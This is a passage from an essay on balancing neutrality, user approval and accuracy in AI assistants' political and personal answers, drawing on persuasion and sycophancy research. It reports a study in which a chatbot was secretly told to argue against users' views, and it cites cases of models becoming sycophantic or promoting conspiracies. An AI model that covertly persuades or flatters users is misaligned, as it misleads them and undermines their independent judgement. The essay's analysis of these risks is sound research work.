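| Energy Department clause | No viewpoint favoured by default | Design must follow both principles | Test summaries and notice of important changes |
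| GSA clause | Government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy | Seven days' notice of changes that materially increase bias |
| EU Digital Services Act | No required balance of views | Must reduce systemic risks, but may still pursue approval | Audits, researcher access and an ad repository |

A developer may also have to explain to one government the changes it made to comply with another's rules. Under Vought's memo, US agencies can request extra information from vendors, including any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations. If OpenAI changed how ChatGPT chose its news sources in order to meet its European duties, a US agency could ask about the change and consider whether the result was still neutral.

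## Arguments over which aim should come first

Company rules and government contracts can rank neutrality above popularity, but they give few reasons. People who give reasons usually start from one of four priorities: reflecting the sources, trusting users, being accurate, or having several kinds of assistant on the market.

### Sources first

The main argument for putting the sources first is that an assistant gives its account to millions of people in private, where no one else can reply. A newspaper columnist who dislikes a carbon tax reaches fewer readers, and other columnists reply. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives scale as a reason for caution, because nudging so many people towards Claude's own views could have "an outsized effect on society". OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version) describes the goal of an assistant as "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

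A developer can influence a debate without meaning to. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which people talked about politics with several models that had been instructed to include their own thoughts but not to persuade anyone. People of every political orientation became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Stray doesn't treat the shift itself as proof of bias, but it would be a problem if the models had left out important information.

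*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An answer that leaves out the carbon tax refunds falls somewhere in between, because the user can inspect the reasons it gives but not the one it omits.

The main objection to putting neutrality first is that no widely used service can avoid influencing public debate. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect was impossible. For example, telling people that 60 of 100 sources favour a carbon tax will probably help its supporters, because some readers follow the majority.

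A defender of the mirror design can reply that it is meant to be neutral only in procedure, applying the same rule whichever side benefits. That answers the charge of favouritism, but the rule still gives little space to a new idea, however good, because very few sources cover it at first.

OpenAI tries to soften this by asking for attention in proportion to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". But those standards can conflict, since a new idea with strong evidence may not yet be widely accepted.

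### Users first

Usually only the person asking knows what they want an answer for. Urminsky, speaking to Chicago Booth Review, warns researchers against deciding which outcome is better and then blaming the technology when users don't reach it. Someone who searches for the benefits of caffeine to win an argument with a friend wants one-sided material and isn't misled by getting it.

OpenAI appeals to "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. LMArena's operators went further and defended optimising models for the preferences of millions of people. Fisher and colleagues add that users may see attempts at neutrality as censorship. A more practical argument is that even a perfectly balanced assistant can't inform people if they don't use it.

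Critics reply that people can't judge what an answer has left out. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that users trust and prefer agreeable chatbots, which influence their opinions in ways they don't notice. A defender could answer that the same is true of newspapers and friends, and that adults are free to choose both. But users of an agreeable assistant may think it has no politics, whereas people who pick a partisan newspaper generally know its politics.

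*Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of whether AI systems downplay their creators' controversies, starts from users' interests but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that a rational user wants unbiased information, because they want a tool that serves its manufacturer's goals only where that also benefits them. On this view, a thumbs-up is weaker evidence of what users want than the answer they would choose after seeing what each one omitted. The most convincing version of the users-first position therefore supports a balanced default, with the freedom to ask for something else.

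### Accuracy first

A claim can be false even if many sources support it and many users like it. xAI comes closest to making truth its slogan. *Corporate Loyalty* quotes the company's aim of making Grok "maximally truth-seeking" and "politically neutral". These goals conflict whenever one side of a political dispute has its facts wrong.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, give a good reason not to rely on users' approval to keep an AI accurate. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than people who heard the case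 against it did, and came away trusting AI more. Training on those ratings would therefore reward the model that argued for the conspiracy.

A simple instruction to give only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Later corrections also reversed the effect on people's beliefs. So accuracy doesn't prevail by default, but a developer can do a lot to support it.

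If accuracy comes first, someone still has to decide what is accurate, and a developer that gets it wrong will repeat the mistake to every user. Accuracy also can't settle questions of value. The best reply is to use accuracy only to judge which factual claims either side may use, not which side is right. The assistant can also show its evidence so that others can find errors.

Even this limited job can conflict with putting the sources first. Fisher and colleagues point out that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so representing all of them could mean including worse information. If 15 of the 40 sources against a carbon tax relied on a false figure, an accurate assistant would have to correct it, and the case against the tax would look weaker than it does in the sources.

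### Plural supply

Stray and colleagues accept that there are good arguments for AI designed for advocacy, and they don't want every assistant to be neutral. But they regard having some widely used and broadly trusted assistants as an essential public good. A trade union could then offer an assistant that argues openly for its members' interests, and anyone who doubted that assistant's case against a carbon tax could ask a broadly trusted one.

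Their reasoning comes partly from conflict mediation, where mediators stay neutral to keep the trust of both sides. They acknowledge that a mediator who openly belongs to one side can sometimes work well. Neutrality also has a long history in the press. Fisher and colleagues trace it to the "marketplace of ideas", which they credit to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes in 1919.

However, people may choose the assistant that agrees with them and never consult another. Fisher and colleagues add that newcomers face social and economic barriers, and that a diverse market helps only if people know each system's leanings. They suggest a "political nutrition label" describing a model's biases on different kinds of issue and where they might come from.

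Defenders of plural supply can reply that an open advocate is less dangerous than a hidden one. That is probably true, but as Fisher and colleagues warn, a bias can influence people even when they know about it. The position also allows a union to build a partisan assistant without settling how ChatGPT or Gemini should answer the hundreds of millions of people who never chose a side.

### How much a slanted assistant can change

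All these arguments depend on how much an assistant can influence people, which in experiments can be a great deal. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people including professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues and did research in advance.

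People also resist persuasion less when they think it comes from AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people apparently see no point in arguing with a machine whose position they think is fixed.

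In ordinary use, the influence may be far smaller. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with web search, file uploads and a voice mode for 3,160 American voters to use. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

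The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On this yes-or-no measure, the effect of covert argument could easily have been zero, but a finer scale detected a small shift, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and conversation starters to create more openings. Lack of exposure wasn't the whole explanation, because people whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Its arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per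 conversation compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, but their use of it did not clearly drop during the study. Velez and colleagues also had a reward model score covert and open replies to the same messages, and the covert replies scored higher. User approval may therefore protect somewhat against heavy-handed propaganda, but much less against subtle propaganda.

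These results are reassuring about a company that wants to slip its politics into chats about holidays and spreadsheets, but less so about someone who asks whether a carbon tax is a good idea, because that user has already raised a political topic. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were about elections or voting. The results are also limited because the experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions. Training a model to persuade, or giving it biased sources, might work better.

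An AI optimised for popularity would also agree with its users, and agreement may affect them differently than argument does. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The AI weakened those views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that it could strengthen them.

If that result holds up, an assistant that agrees with people about the carbon tax will mostly leave their views unchanged. They lose a chance to learn the other side's case, but that is much less serious than mass persuasion. Agreement seems to have more effect in personal quarrels, where Cheng and colleagues found that it made people more certain they were right and less willing to apologise.

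Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) also finds that AI is more persuasive in studies than in the real world. But Velez and colleagues caution that even small effects could matter in a close election, and that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots for more things.

### What users would otherwise have consulted

Whether an agreeable assistant does harm also depends on what it replaces. Tappin makes this point in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, discussing Cheng and colleagues' finding that models endorsed people's actions more often than humans did. The humans in that comparison were mostly strangers on the internet and advice columnists. Most people with a problem at home would presumably talk to a friend or relative, who might be even more agreeable than the chatbot.

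Tappin describes experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety in which people who used older versions of ChatGPT ended up with beliefs about as accurate as those of people who searched the web. Both groups did better than people who looked nothing up. Compared with material written by expert bodies such as the World Health Organization, chatbots had mixed results and were sometimes worse.

For political persuasion, the alternative to a chatbot may be an advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Tappin considers the evidence on video advertisements mixed and adds that far more people will watch a video advertisement for 30 seconds than will discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes.

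The choice of comparison could have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm by leading people to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". Tappin found no guidance on whether "otherwise" means no AI, a different AI or some other source.

Tappin's point is right about the effects of using AI at all, but a developer choosing between two designs is comparing them with each other. Suppose there are ten important points about the carbon tax that its opponents tend not to know. In this invented example, a user learns eight of them from a balanced assistant, three from an agreeable one, and one from the partisan website they would otherwise read. The agreeable assistant is better than the website, but the balanced one is better than both.

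The balanced assistant loses this advantage only if it drives enough users back to the website. If a share *q* of them leave and nobody leaves the agreeable one, the balanced design teaches more on average as long as:

8(1 − q) + 1q > 3

That holds until about 71% of its users have left. An unused assistant does inform nobody, but this justifies optimising for popularity only if balance is extremely unpopular. On most issues, the PARETO ratings give no sign that it is.

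### Three rules for combining the aims

Approval and balance both have value, so a developer could look for a rule that accommodates both. Three obvious options are to let approval shape only the style of an answer, to make neutrality a default that users can visibly change, and to maximise approval while limiting how far answers can depart from the sources. The table applies each rule to a settled fact, a contested policy and a personal dispute.

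| Question | Approval shapes only style | Neutral default that users can change | Approval within a distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans warming the climate? | "Yes", in whatever tone and length the user likes | "Yes", unless the user asks for the sceptics' case | "Yes", with a little extra doubt for sceptics |
| Is a carbon tax a good idea? | The same 60 to 40 account for everyone, worded differently | The 60 to 40 account, unless the user asks for one side | An account that leans somewhat towards the user |
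| Was I wrong to leave my partner with all the housework during my exams? | The same judgement for everyone, put kindly or bluntly | Both people's perspectives, unless the user asks for support | As much agreement as the user likes |

### Letting approval shape only the style

This is probably the most appealing rule, because nobody's view of a carbon tax should depend on whether the answer uses bullet points. But style and substance are hard to separate.

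In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote answers from real conversations to sound warmer, while aiming to keep the same content, and trained five models on the results. The models' error rate on factual questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

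Training on blunt, unemotional rewrites of the same conversations didn't cause a consistent drop, so warmth seems to be responsible rather than retraining in general. The warmer models also did about as well as before on mathematics tests and, except for the smallest one, general knowledge tests, so a developer who ran only those would have missed the problem. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may separate warmth from agreement better, but a developer can't assume that they do.

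Rewarding a friendly tone can change a model's answer even on a settled fact. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the GPT-4o update as a case where a model became sycophantic although its developer's rules discouraged sycophancy.

On a contested policy, length and clarity cause more problems than tone. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed AI's persuasive advantage over human experts to its ability to supply more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. Three detailed paragraphs for the carbon tax and one against it are therefore unlikely to be equally persuasive. Urminsky's finding about short closing caveats supports this conclusion.

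If users prefer short answers, somebody has to decide which arguments to cut. An assistant rewarded for being easy to read would also gradually favour whichever side has the simpler argument. For example, it takes one short sentence to say that a policy will raise heating bills, but several to explain how a refund would leave many households better off.

In a personal dispute, the tone of an answer can convey much of its judgement. Anthropic gives the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight brings clarity and that grief reflects how much the person cared. This answer is humane, but it depends on choosing what to emphasise, and Anthropic also lists selective emphasis among the ways to deceive someone. Selective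 emphasis is deceptive if it leaves the person believing something false, which a thumbs-up doesn't measure.

It would help here, as with maximum equal approval, to settle an answer's claims and the weight each gets before anyone rates it. A separate check could then compare the claims before and after rewriting. It would catch a rewrite that left out the refund, but probably not a sympathetic opening that the user takes for approval.

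### A neutral default that users can change

OpenAI already follows this rule by ranking objectivity as a default. Its October 2025 Model Spec also limits outside customisation of ChatGPT that would introduce biases or omissions and make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

This rule works best for the carbon tax, because a user who asks for one side's case knows why the answer is one-sided. It also works for a single request about a settled fact. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know aren't the speaker's own view. An essay arguing that the climate isn't changing can be performative if the user asked for it as an exercise.

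A saved setting is riskier because someone who tells an assistant in January to answer as a climate sceptic may read its answers in June as plain reports of the evidence. A friend who sees a screenshot is even less likely to know about the setting. To keep the change visible, the assistant would have to mention it in every answer it affects. It would be safer to let settings change which arguments the assistant presents on disputed questions, but never what it says about settled facts.

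A different weakness is that, in personal disputes, a user's choice can affect someone who hasn't agreed to it. If a user openly asks the AI to "just take my side", that choice may affect whether the partner who did all the housework gets an apology.

The neutral default can also be unhelpful. OpenAI's example of a good answer to someone wondering whether to break up with a partner leaves the decision to the user and asks when their feelings began to change. That is sensible, because only the user knows what they want from the relationship. But if someone has plainly broken a promise and asks whether to apologise, setting out both perspectives would be evasive, and an honest assistant would sometimes have to say yes. Anthropic uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers given to placate people.

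### A limit on distance from the sources

The last rule treats balance as a constraint and approval as the goal:

maximise the user's approval of the answer, subject to D(answer, sources) ≤ d

*D* measures how far the mix of views in the answer is from the mix in the named sources, and *d* is the largest distance the developer allows. Ordinary RLHF and Shapira and colleagues' correction to it both measure distance from the starting model instead.

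Suppose an answer may depart from the split in its sources by at most *d*, here 10 percentage points, and users prefer answers that agree with them. If the sources split 60 to 40 in favour of the carbon tax, an opponent of the tax will get an account that splits 50 to 50, and a supporter will get one that splits 70 to 30. Both answers obey the rule, but they are 20 points apart. Training for approval pushes every answer to the limit, so *d* determines how much each answer favours the user's view.

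A limit set as a fixed number of percentage points works badly for a settled fact. If 97 of 100 sources accept that humans are warming the climate, a 10-point limit would let an assistant give the doubters 13% of the account instead of 3%.

KL divergence is a better measure here because it penalises changes to a rare view more heavily. Moving the carbon tax account from 60/40 to 50/50 gives a divergence of about 0.02. With that as the limit, the doubters' share could rise from 3% to about 7%. This is an improvement, but a sceptic would still see more than twice as much doubt as the sources contain. A developer could set *d* to zero for settled facts, but that would return to the accuracy-first position and its main difficulty, which is deciding which facts are settled.

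The effect of the limit also depends on what it measures. An answer can give each side the right share of words and still favour one side by putting its best argument first and the other side's weakest last.

The rule fails completely for the quarrel about housework. The only source is the user's own account, which gives only the user's side, so an answer that agrees with every word has a distance of zero. Adding general advice about relationships would help only a little, because it doesn't cover what happened in that house. A developer would do better to treat the partner as a missing source. The assistant would then explain what the partner might say and which facts would change its judgement, such as whether the couple had agreed on the arrangement beforehand.
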